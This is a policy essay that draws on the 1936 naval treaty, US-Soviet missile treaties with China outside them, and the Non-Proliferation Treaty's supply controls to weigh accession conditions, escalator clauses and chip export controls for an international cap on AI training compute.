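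To use the clause properly, members had to know what Japan was building. They had known more under the earlier treaties, which required Japan to report the size of each new ship. According to Hansard, the navy minister, Duff Cooper, told Parliament in June 1937 that this exchange had ended with the treaties and that Japan had not informed Britain of its battleship plans. Leaving the treaties freed Japan from the limits and also deprived the remaining members of much of the evidence they needed.

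They relied instead on rumour and inference. In December 1936 the American ambassador in Tokyo reported that naval attachés there thought Japan might build battleships of 50,000 tons (Grew 1936, *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*). His British colleague had told him in confidence that Japan was testing 18-inch guns. The Japanese navy minister had just said publicly that the navy meant to keep its construction secret. Early in 1938 a question to Eden put the rumoured size at 43,000 tons, and *Time* put it at 46,000.

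On 5 February 1938 the three members told Japan that they would resume their freedom of action unless it gave explicit assurances that reports of oversized Japanese ships were unfounded. Eden told Parliament that the reports were "persistent and cumulative" (Hansard, 1938). Japan replied a week later that it would give neither information nor assurances, and it declined to discuss future limits. The members treated the refusal as reason enough to resume their freedom of action, although they had not proved that any oversized ship existed.

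After three months of talks under Article 25, they signed a protocol on 30 June that raised the limit to 45,000 tons and kept the gun limit at 16 inches. Cooper said Britain had wanted a lower tonnage, but this was the lowest they could agree on (statement in Hansard). Britain announced that it would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the time being, and hoped the other European powers would do the same.

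The members had guessed too low. The Yamato, which Japan had laid down in November 1937, displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns.

### Whether the clauses helped

The two clauses made a treaty possible after Japan had left. The United States could accept a 14-inch limit because it knew it would not have to observe the limit alone. When Japan refused, the members loosened one limit, and fifteen months later another, but they kept the rules on submarines and aircraft carriers and went on sharing their building plans. Italy joined in December 1938, after both changes. An accession condition like the test ban's would have left the members without a treaty, and without an escalator clause they would have had to break the treaty to loosen its limits.

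General treaty law would be a poor substitute for such a clause. It lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members in AI might qualify. But that rule covers only changes the parties did not foresee, which would be hard for governments to claim if they had discussed outsiders during the negotiations.

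Davis told the senators that governments had denounced the Washington Treaty because it was rigid, and that a more flexible one might last longer. He was defending his own treaty, and his argument does not fit Japan very well. The Washington Treaty had no escalator, and a member that felt threatened could only ask for a conference. But Japan objected to its share, which a clause on building by outsiders would not have changed.

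The clauses also failed to bring Japan in. In the ten-state model, an accession condition works by threatening a holdout with the loss of the others' restraint. The gun clause was a mild threat of this kind: Japan would face 16-inch guns if it refused and 14-inch guns if it joined. The threat was believable because the American navy preferred the larger gun, but it was too small to matter to a navy planning for 18-inch guns. Grew's attachés suspected that Japan hoped to offset its smaller numbers by building very large ships that would make existing ones obsolete. The threat of a race does not persuade a state to join a limit if that state expects to gain from the race.

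Japan's decision to stay out also changed the limits for countries that had no quarrel with it. On the day Britain signed the protocol with France and the United States, it signed another with Germany. Because of rumours about Japan, Britain thus allowed its most dangerous neighbour to build larger battleships. Britain also sought a protocol with the Soviet Union, and then agreed with Poland to replace the 35,000-ton figure in their treaty because the other agreements had changed.

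Article 4 also had no provision for restoring the 14-inch limit if Japan joined after the deadline, and departures under Article 25 could last for the rest of the treaty's term. Members had agreed to consult in 1940 about a new treaty with lower limits, but by then Britain and France were at war.

As with accession conditions, the value of an escalator clause for AI depends largely on what the members fear. It protects them from being overtaken, but it raises the risk of a catastrophe, because one developer's dangerous training run would allow every other developer to attempt one.

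### The same clauses in a compute limit

Suppose several states, including the United States, agree to a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP on training runs if China ratifies by 1 January 2028, and 10^26 FLOP if it does not. China stays out, so the members start with the higher ceiling. Their escalator clause lets them exceed it if an outsider trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. In 2029 satellites find a Chinese data centre drawing 40 megawatts, enough for about 40,000 H100s. In 90 days at 40% of peak speed, those chips could complete a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

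The satellite images show only that China could have done such a run. The same chips might have been answering users' questions with existing models for those 90 days. To show that the run took place, members would need an informant, intercepted records, or a finished model whose published details or abilities implied that much compute. They could instead follow the naval powers' example of 1938 and ask China to admit inspectors by a set date, treating a refusal as the trigger. But a government may have other reasons to keep inspectors out of a data centre, and members that wanted a higher ceiling would welcome a refusal as an excuse to raise it.

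The lower ceiling would be even harder to protect in this way. An outsider needs only a tenth as many chips to pass 10^25 FLOP as to pass 10^26, so satellites may miss its data centre. The outsider could then overtake members without their ever having the evidence they need to release themselves from the limit.

Drafters could improve on the 1936 text by fixing the next ceiling in advance, for example at 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and by restoring the old one if the outsider later joined. They would also have to shorten the three-month wait. The Yamato took four years to build, so members that heard about it early could still respond before it went to sea, but a 90-day training run would be over by the time the consultations ended. It may therefore be safer to start the process when an outsider acquires enough chips for the run. Finke's proposed four months' notice for withdrawal also starts at that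 point. The members would then sometimes raise their ceiling in response to a run the outsider never intended to do.

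## Two powers limited, a third free: missile treaties with China outside

The remaining naval powers began loosening their limits as soon as Japan refused the lower gun limit in 1937, but the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited their long-range nuclear weapons for about half a century while China accepted no limits. The two sides first checked compliance by satellite, and later treaties added inspections inside each other's bases. The last treaty expired on 5 February 2026, while the American government was insisting that any new one include China.

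### From satellites to inspectors

| Agreement | What it limited | How the two sides checked | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Missile launchers | Satellites and other remote methods | Expired in 1977 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | As in SALT I | The United States left in 2002 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Launchers, including those for missiles with several warheads | Mainly as in SALT I | Never ratified |
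| INF Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km (banned) | Inspections on site | The United States left in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | 1,600 missiles and bombers, 6,000 warheads | Inspections and data exchange | Expired in 2009 |
| START II, 1993 | Fewer warheads, and only one on each land-based missile | Inspections and data exchange | Never took effect |
| New START, 2010 | 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads | Inspections and data exchange | Expired in 2026 |

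The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted missile defences, and the Interim Agreement, or SALT I, froze the number of launchers, mainly land silos and submarine tubes. According to the State Department history in *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the United States then had 1,054 land-based long-range missiles. The Soviet Union had about 1,500 and was adding some 200 a year.

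The negotiators wanted limits that each side could check without entering the other's territory. They chose to limit launchers, which satellites can photograph, and each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide what it was building. But satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and the United States was fitting several to each. Each new Minuteman III carried three warheads and went into a silo whose previous missile had carried one, so the number of American warheads kept growing under the freeze. A freeze on the number of AI data centres would leave a similar gap, because owners could replace their chips with faster ones.

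SALT I was to last five years unless a fuller agreement replaced it. To press for one, the American delegation warned that failure to reach a fuller agreement within five years could be grounds for leaving the ABM Treaty (*Interim Agreement*, Federation of American Scientists, 1972). The five years ended in 1977 without a fuller agreement, but the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty for another 25 years. A threat to abandon an early step if the next does not follow is hard to carry out when the early step is useful in itself.

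SALT II was completed in 1979, but Soviet troops then entered Afghanistan and the US Senate never approved the treaty. Both governments still observed its main limits until 1986, according to the encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties*.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required much closer checks. Its main target, the Soviet SS-20, was a mobile missile that crews could hide and move quickly. The U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* describes how inspectors confirmed the initial lists of missiles, watched crews destroy them and visited declared sites at short notice. Each side could also monitor the gates of one of the other's missile plants for up to 13 years. The two countries eliminated 2,692 missiles by 1991. The complete ban made verification easier, because finding even one banned missile would prove a violation.

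Negotiators could then limit warheads as well as launchers. START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, cut each side from 10,000–12,000 warheads to 6,000. FAS's *START* (1991) describes three phases of cuts over seven years, each ending with equal limits for both sides. The treaty provided for twelve types of inspection, and FAS reports initial visits to 72 former Soviet and 35 American facilities. Both countries reached the final level on schedule, on 5 December 2001.

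The earlier treaties made these checks more acceptable, since officers who had already opened their missile bases under the INF Treaty had less to fear from opening them again. But the move from satellites to inspectors also depended on a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and accepted inspections in principle the next year. A compute agreement could start with satellites and chip registers in the hope of adding inspections later, but success with the first stage would not guarantee that inspections followed.

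Outsiders also delayed START I. The Soviet Union broke up five months after signing it, leaving strategic weapons in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as well as Russia. Russia would not let the treaty take effect until the other three had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. Ukraine joined last, in late 1994, in return for security assurances and aid. The condition worked, probably because Moscow still controlled the launch codes and the three new states badly needed outside support. According to NTI, a research organisation on nuclear risks, the signatories exchanged data and started some inspections soon after signing, so the three-year delay did not stop all progress.

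### Two treaties fall together

START II would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. Russia ratified it in 2000, but on conditions that included keeping the ABM Treaty. Missile defences are a greater worry for a country that cuts its arsenal, because they could stop a larger share of its remaining missiles. In June 2002 the United States left the ABM Treaty, and the next day Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II.

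In the 1960s the American government planned a light defence of its cities, mainly against a future Chinese force, but it gave up that option in the 1972 treaty. China then had no missile that could reach the American mainland, so the restriction made little difference to American security. By 2002 the government expected countries such as North Korea, which were far weaker than Russia or even China, to have small missile arsenals soon, and the same restriction kept it from defending against them. An outsider can therefore undermine an agreement long before it catches up with the members, if the agreement prevents them from protecting themselves against it. A compute limit would have this weakness if it stopped members from training the models they needed to defend against an outsider's cyberattacks.

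The two countries had also signed the Moscow Treaty in May 2002, shortly before the American withdrawal took effect. The treaty set lower warhead limits but, as NTI notes, had no verification rules of its own. New START restored verification rules, which the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016) describes as less costly and complex than the original ones.

New START lost its most demanding checks first. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data. Both Russia and the United States said they were still keeping to the numerical limits, which expired in 2026. Each side can still count the other's silos by satellite, but the treaty's ban on concealing them has expired too.

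### Whose missiles count

Britain and France had their own nuclear missiles, and the Soviet Union expected to face them alongside the American ones. In May 1972 its delegation declared that the United States and its NATO allies could together have up to 50 modern missile submarines with 800 launchers. The Americans already had 41 submarines and 656 launchers, which left 9 submarines and 144 launchers for the allies. The Soviet Union claimed the right to add a corresponding number of submarines if the allies built more.

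This was an escalator clause that only the Soviets recognised. The Americans rejected it, and both sides repeated their positions on the day of signing. The limits in the agreement made it easier to leave the dispute unresolved. SALT I allowed the Soviet Union 950 submarine launchers and the United States 710. The Soviets described the difference as partial compensation for the American advantage in submarine basing, but the Americans never accepted this reasoning.

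The dispute returned in the INF talks. The Soviet Union first proposed a ceiling of 300 medium-range missiles and aircraft on each side, with British and French forces counting towards the Western total. In 1985 it asked to be allowed as many SS-20 warheads as the United States, Britain and France had together. The United States insisted on a treaty that covered only American and Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union eventually gave way, and the final treaty did not limit British or French forces.

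West Germany's 72 Pershing IA missiles still held up the talks in 1987, because the Soviet Union wanted their American-owned warheads included. Chancellor Helmut Kohl then announced that his country would dismantle the missiles if the two powers scrapped all of theirs. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* concludes that the agreement became possible only after this declaration.

China might similarly demand that an AI agreement cover data centres in Britain, Japan or the Gulf that American companies use. Making those countries parties to the main agreement could give each of them a veto. They could instead promise, as Kohl did, to apply the limits once the United States and China had applied them. China would then know that American companies could not move their training to an allied country, and the allies would not have to apply the limits first.

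### China and the end of the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty applied worldwide, so it removed Soviet missiles that could reach most of Asia, including China. China gave up nothing in return and kept building missiles with the banned ranges. Harry Harris, the head of American forces in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that China had more than 2,000 ballistic and cruise missiles, about 95% of which would have violated the treaty if China had been a member.

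The official reason for the American withdrawal was a Russian violation, and the U.S. Department of Defense account of the treaty mentions no other. The United States first accused Russia of breaking the ban in 2014, and later identified the missile as the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile. Russia denied the violation. The treaty allowed inspections for only thirteen years after it took effect, so by 2014 inspectors had no right to investigate. The United States suspended its obligations in February 2019 and withdrew in August.

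China mattered too. When President Trump announced in October 2018 that he intended to leave the treaty, he complained that Russia and China were both building such missiles while the United States was not. The day after the withdrawal, his defence secretary, Mark Esper, said he wanted to place new missiles in Asia. The United States had also stayed in the treaty for five years after first accusing Russia of violating it, which suggests the violation alone might not have been enough to make it leave.

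But the two causes are difficult to separate. The American government spent some of those five years trying to bring Russia back into compliance, and without the violation it would have found it much harder to justify its withdrawal to its allies. Third parties may even have contributed to the violation. In 2007 President Putin complained that Russia would find it difficult to stay in the treaty while countries near its borders developed such missiles.

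The treaty allowed its members no missiles of this kind, so China had been ahead of them for decades rather than catching up. Members of a complete ban fall behind as soon as any outsider has what they gave up. They can tolerate this for a long time if they have substitutes, as the United States did with missiles on ships and aircraft.

### The demand that China join

Trump first pressed for a three-way nuclear treaty during his first term, when China had 200 to 300 warheads. The United States and Russia each had a little over 6,000, including retired warheads waiting to be dismantled. President Biden did not require China to join, and in 2021 he and Putin extended New START for five years.

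When New START expired, China had more than 600 warheads, up from 200 in 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* puts the United States and Russia at over 5,000 each. *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, on the Polish defence site Portal Obronny, gives figures that exclude retired warheads: 3,700 for the United States and 4,400 for Russia. By that count, China's arsenal was about a sixth the size of the American one. Experts expect China to have about 1,000 warheads by 2030.

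Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump did not accept. His under secretary of state for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, said that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate". Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Russia replied that Britain and France should then be covered too. Together, these demands would add China, Britain and France to a treaty between two countries, and none of the five had to sign.

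China says it refuses because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. A freeze would lock in that difference, and matching China's present level would require the other two to give up more than four-fifths of their warheads. According to Portal Obronny, China also argues that it needs secrecy because it promises never to use nuclear weapons first. Enough of its missiles must survive an attack for it to retaliate, and data about their locations would help an enemy destroy them.

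An AI agreement could avoid the first objection. A ceiling on individual training runs can be the same for every country, so a state with fewer chips could sign without accepting permanent inferiority. A limit on each country's total stock of chips would bring the problem back. The secrecy objection is also weaker, because knowing where a data centre is doesn't usually let a rival destroy the owner's ability to retaliate. That may change if armed forces come to depend on a few large data centres.

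### What has replaced New START

Nothing had replaced the treaty by the start of December 2026. American and Russian negotiators agreed in February that quick talks were needed, but by August the two governments were not holding any, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said the talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

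Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no negotiations on limits (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's declaration. A week later, his aide Yuri Ushakov said no separate three-way consultations were planned yet, though diplomats could arrange further steps themselves (Bashinform, *Ушаков*, 2026).

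The United States and Russia still warn each other before certain missile launches, and Russia and China have a similar agreement. *From declaration to feasibility* (European Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) suggests extending such warnings to all three countries. It also discusses a more ambitious idea, a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers for each country. China would probably stay below that number even if it loaded every launcher it has, so it could accept the limit now and be restrained only if it kept building. States that trail in AI might similarly agree to a compute ceiling they cannot yet reach, although they would have less reason to stay in the agreement once they could reach it.

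### Whether restraint ends as the third catches up

From SALT I until the early 2000s, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, reached a series of arms agreements without asking China to join. They had so many more weapons than China that even deep cuts left them far ahead. This supports the view that two leaders can restrain themselves while a third is far behind. An AI agreement between the United States and China could work the same way, with the next most advanced developer left outside.

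Yet each cut also made China's arsenal more important. If China had kept exactly 250 warheads throughout, all of them ready for use, they would have equalled 4% of the START I limit, 16% of the New START limit and half of a limit of 500. Lowering a compute ceiling has the same effect, because outsiders need fewer chips to exceed it. Members might therefore accept a high ceiling without a third country but reasonably refuse to lower it until that country joined.

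The INF withdrawal and the expiry of New START fit the opposite view, that restraint ends as the third power catches up, but the timing fits less well. Trump demanded China's inclusion when its arsenal was less than a twentieth the size of the American one, and Biden extended New START soon afterwards, while China's arsenal was growing. In 2026 China was still far behind in warheads. American officials worried instead about how fast it was building and about possibly having to deter Russia and China at the same time.

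Russia had also broken or suspended both treaties before they ended. There is no case in which China's arsenal grew while Russia complied fully and was on good terms with the United States, so we can't tell from history whether China's growth alone would have ended the limits. The same handful of governments negotiated all these treaties, so they are closer to one long case than to seven separate ones. China may also have built more in response to American missile defences, which the ABM Treaty restricted until 2002, rather than because others were holding back.

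The events of 2026 offer some evidence on whether refusing to accept limits without a holdout persuades it to join. Ten months after the United States refused to keep the limits without China, China had agreed only to a dialogue. It had benefited from limits on American weapons, but apparently not enough to accept limits of its own to restore them. Ten months is a short time in arms control, and China could still change its mind if the United States starts a large build-up.

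The United States and Russia could instead have kept New START's limits and added an escalator clause that let both exceed 1,550 deployed warheads once China's arsenal passed, say, 1,000. The drawback for the United States is that raising the limit to counter China would also have let Russia build more. But without a treaty, Russia can build more whether or not China's arsenal grows.

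## Withholding supplies: the Non-Proliferation Treaty and AI chips

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 started without several states that could build nuclear weapons. Countries that sold reactors and uranium later used those sales to pressure the states still outside. Two proposals would use AI chips in the same way, but this could sway only an outsider that needs foreign chips and believes that joining would get them.

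### A start without the holdouts

The NPT divides its members into two classes. States that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons, but they must not help others get them and must negotiate on disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all their nuclear material. In return, they can share in civilian nuclear technology.

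The Non-Proliferation Treaty could take effect only after its three depositaries (the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain) and 40 other states had ratified it. This happened in March 1970, less than two years after the treaty opened for signature. The three depositaries had promoted the treaty, and no other country could block it.

Many important countries were outside the treaty, including France and China, which already had nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan, Israel, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa had not signed, and West Germany, Italy and Japan had signed but did not ratify until 1975 or 1976. Members could accept this because most of them had no plans to build a bomb, many had a nuclear-armed ally, the depositaries did not have to give up any weapons, and any member could leave with three months' notice.

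Most of the states that had stayed outside the treaty eventually joined. South Africa joined in 1991, after dismantling its six bombs. France and China joined in 1992 and gave up little, since the treaty let both keep their arsenals. Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined. None of them had exploded a device by the 1967 cut-off, so they would have to disarm to become members. A compute limit that let today's leaders keep their most capable models but stopped everyone else from training similar ones would create the same obstacle for latecomers.

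### Suppliers agree on a condition

Article III of the treaty forbids members to export nuclear material or equipment to a state without recognised nuclear weapons unless the IAEA inspects the material. This rule covered only what the buyer imported and what it made with those imports. An outsider could buy a reactor, admit inspectors to it, and run an uninspected one nearby. In that respect outsiders got better terms than members without nuclear weapons, who had to open all their nuclear facilities to inspectors.

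In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common rules that each government applies through its own export licences. France took part from the start, although it was still outside the NPT. Its participation mattered because a single willing seller can undo the others' restraint.

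That happened at Tarapur, an Indian power station with two American-built reactors. In 1978 the United States began requiring buyers to accept inspection of all their nuclear sites, and India refused. France agreed to supply the fuel instead, and the station kept running. The whole group did not adopt full inspection as a condition of supply until 1992, and it exempted existing agreements. Russia used this exemption to build reactors in India, and China later claimed it for new reactors in Pakistan.

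There is little evidence that the 1992 rule recruited members. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa had already accepted full inspections in 1991, mainly because their governments and security situations had changed, although some suppliers were demanding such inspections by then. India, Pakistan and Israel had weapons programmes that could continue without imports. The rule did make it harder to hold out. By 2008 India's power reactors were running at about half their capacity, largely because they lacked uranium.

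### The exemption for India

In 2005 President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, agreed to reopen nuclear trade. India promised to separate its civilian and military sites and to place 14 of its 22 power reactors, including some still under construction, under IAEA inspection by 2014, while the other eight would stay closed to inspectors. It also promised to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing and to follow the suppliers' export rules.

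The Nuclear Suppliers Group could exempt India from the requirement of full inspection only by consensus, which gave each of its 45 members a veto. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out for tighter terms, including an end to trade if India tested a nuclear weapon again. They settled for a restated Indian promise not to test and a procedure for consultation. The group granted the exemption on 6 September 2008.

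Critics saw the exemption as a reward for holding out. India had refused the treaty for forty years and tested bombs in 1974 and 1998, and it now received nearly the same access to reactors and fuel as states that had renounced nuclear weapons. Importing uranium for its civilian reactors also left India more of its own uranium for bombs. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and did not get it, which suggested that the exemption depended on India's size and its value as a partner against China.

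Supporters of the agreement, including the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, saw it as bringing India partly into the non-proliferation system. India had not disarmed after three decades of restrictions, and nobody expected it to after another decade. The agreement opened more of India's reactors to inspectors and committed India, a potential exporter, to the suppliers' rules.

The supporters were probably right that full membership was never on offer. But India had already stopped testing in 1998, and the reactors it opened to inspection were not its main source of material for weapons, so the suppliers largely rewarded India for things it was already doing. A similar bargain over AI would carry more risk, because a single uninspected data centre could be enough to break a compute ceiling, while India's eight uninspected reactors could add bombs to an arsenal that already existed. Under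 a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, members could safely exempt a site only if it had far fewer than the 3,200 or so H100 chips that would reach the ceiling in 90 days.

North Korea shows the limits of this kind of pressure on a state that has already joined. It entered the NPT in 1985, partly to obtain Soviet power reactors. In 1992 inspectors found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. It announced its withdrawal the next year, suspended it, and in 1994 accepted an American promise of two power reactors, which were never finished. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Its plutonium came from a reactor it had built itself, so other countries could not stop the programme by cutting off supplies.

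### Chips in exchange for regulation

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the nuclear arrangement. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a state unless it regulated frontier training to an international standard. A new International AI Agency would write the standard and check compliance. Members could reconsider the export restriction if a state that had failed the check later met the standard.

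Belfield thinks AI chips are easier to control than nuclear goods. Each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three. The agreement would therefore need active support from only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It would also not affect ordinary electronics, since fewer than one chip in 400,000 is an advanced AI chip.

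He would introduce it in four phases. Members would first give each chip an identity number and record every transfer in a registry, which could start with reports from just six companies. Next they would make each holder responsible for chips that went missing and audit a random sample. They would then require features built into the chips, such as a way to check a chip's location from how long it takes to respond to a signal. They would refuse chips to states outside the agency only in the last phase, once they knew where their own chips were.

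In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) add restrictions on what outsiders can sell. An International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions, much as aviation authorities judge whether another country supervises its airlines properly. Members would refuse to import goods that incorporate AI from uncertified jurisdictions, as parties to the Montreal Protocol refused refrigerators containing CFCs. Members could also refuse to sell chips to those jurisdictions.

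| | Suppliers' rule of 1992 | Secure Chips Agreement | Jurisdictional certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Inspection of all the state's nuclear material | National regulation of frontier training that meets international safeguards | National laws that meet international standards, and the means to enforce them |
| Certifier | IAEA | International AI Agency | International AI Organization |
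| Penalty | No reactors, fuel or related equipment | No large purchases of advanced AI chips | Members refuse the state's AI products and may refuse it chips |
| Path to joining | Accept full inspection | Meet the safeguards, after which members reassess | Pass the assessment, with help in monitoring companies if the state wants it |

Trager and colleagues also propose a rule that addresses cases like the French supply of Tarapur. A state could keep its own certification only if its laws imposed the trade restrictions on uncertified states. If a certified Brazil went on selling chips to an uncertified neighbour, it would lose its own access to members' markets. Punishing a violator usually requires governments to act together, but under this rule it would happen unless they agreed to prevent it. The drawback is that if one large market left, others could follow, because they would have to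 choose between trading with it and staying certified.

In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could start the plan on their own and use the trade restrictions to get the rest to join.

Import bans on AI would be much harder to enforce than bans on refrigerators. Customs officers cannot tell which model helped to design a car, and a company can download a foreign model without leaving a record at the border. The paper acknowledges that software is harder to control than physical goods. Refusing to sell chips is therefore probably the stronger half of the plan.

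Neither proposal sets a ceiling on training compute. Belfield would require risk assessments and tests for frontier training runs, which he put at 10^26 FLOP in 2024, and Trager and colleagues give the example of requiring a licence above 10^24 FLOP. Members could add a ceiling to the standards, but certification would cover only civilian AI, so a government could stay certified while its military trained a model of any size.

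### American controls in late 2026

The United States already refuses to sell China its best AI chips. It introduced the restrictions in October 2022 and partly eased them in December 2025, when President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* places it two generations behind Nvidia's leading products.

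Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January. Sales to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, or reduce the supply available to those customers. Buyers had to screen their own customers, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and the US government collected a 25% tariff. None of these conditions concerned how China regulates AI training.

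Officials seem to have applied the checks on buyers loosely. A New York Times investigation, described in Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*, found that the listed address of one approved buyer, New Matrix, was an empty building. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said that the official in charge, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed his staff to speed up approvals. An international certifier would need to be more independent of the sellers.

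A new rule restricts Chinese companies' rental of American chips in other countries' data centres, which was generally allowed until November 2026. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, that such rentals would provide about 24% of China's computing capacity by the end of the year. About three-quarters of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia.

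The rule took effect on 19 November. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will give Chinese-owned companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100s. On the assumptions used earlier, 750 H100s could complete a run of about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, so a company could still exceed the MIRI draft's ceiling, though not a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, without anyone needing a licence.

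Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences, with an exception for American companies. The United States may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting imports from them, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

The rule might not survive a challenge in court. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the Commerce Department had advised that export law does not cover providing computing power as a service. The department had also supported a bill to give it that authority, apparently because it thought a new law was needed.

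### How much leverage is left

China did not buy most of the H200s it could have bought. In July, Kessler told Congress that only a very small quantity had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By August, Beijing was issuing its own import licences case by case. Most of each company's American allowance, up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

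On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China but gave no reason. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had already been refusing most deliveries (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)). Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them in.

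If that figure is right, China was turning away computing power equal to nearly a third of its total at the end of 2025. But the figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion in sales of these and similar chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. For 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of their price. The stockpile may be smaller, or Nvidia may not have recorded all of it as sold.

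Beijing apparently refused Nvidia's H200 chips because it preferred a shortage to dependence on a supplier that could cut it off. Republic World notes that Chinese companies face growing demand for computing power. Domestic chips now dominate the Chinese market, according to James, but Huawei's expected output in 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power. Beijing might choose differently if offered Nvidia's newest chips and a reliable supply, since the H200s were old, taxed and subject to American permission.

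Chinese companies also get computing power from smuggled chips and from rentals abroad. Belfield wrote in 2024 that smuggling was small and insignificant by most assessments, but Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of the compute inside China at the end of 2025. If that share still holds, and rentals add as much as the Institute for Progress expects, Chinese companies get roughly half of their computing power from these two sources. Tighter enforcement could therefore hurt them considerably, but the size of these sources also shows how poorly the controls have worked.

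Belfield argues that nobody can stockpile AI chips for long, because a company that stops buying new ones soon cannot compete at the frontier. That holds while the frontier keeps moving, but under a compute limit members would stop at the ceiling, and a developer outside the agreement could pass them using old chips. China's roughly two million H100-equivalents could in principle complete six 10^27 FLOP training runs at once in 90 days. Refusing China new chips would keep it behind the United States if US training were unrestrained, but not if the United States observed a ceiling.

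The leverage is much stronger over countries that have few chips and make none. Shortly before the November rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. This requirement is close to the registry in Belfield's first phase, though Malaysia may have had its own reasons for it. Belfield expects the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent such conditions, but they would still find it hard to build large data centres without the members' chips.

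### Keeping a lead or offering a trade

A government can withhold chips to keep a rival behind, in which case the control should last as long as the rivalry does, whatever the rival agrees to. It can also withhold them to persuade the rival to accept a limit. The control then has to end when the rival accepts the limit, and the rival has to know this in advance. The 1992 nuclear rule worked this way, since a state that opened all its sites to inspectors became eligible to buy.

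American chip controls are mostly meant to preserve a technological lead. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs them, and its announcement of the remote-access rule lists "promoting continued U.S. strategic technology leadership" as part of the bureau's mission (BIS, 2026). Which chips China may buy has depended on their age, the buyer and the state of relations between the American and Chinese presidents. China cannot get access to better chips by limiting its own training runs.

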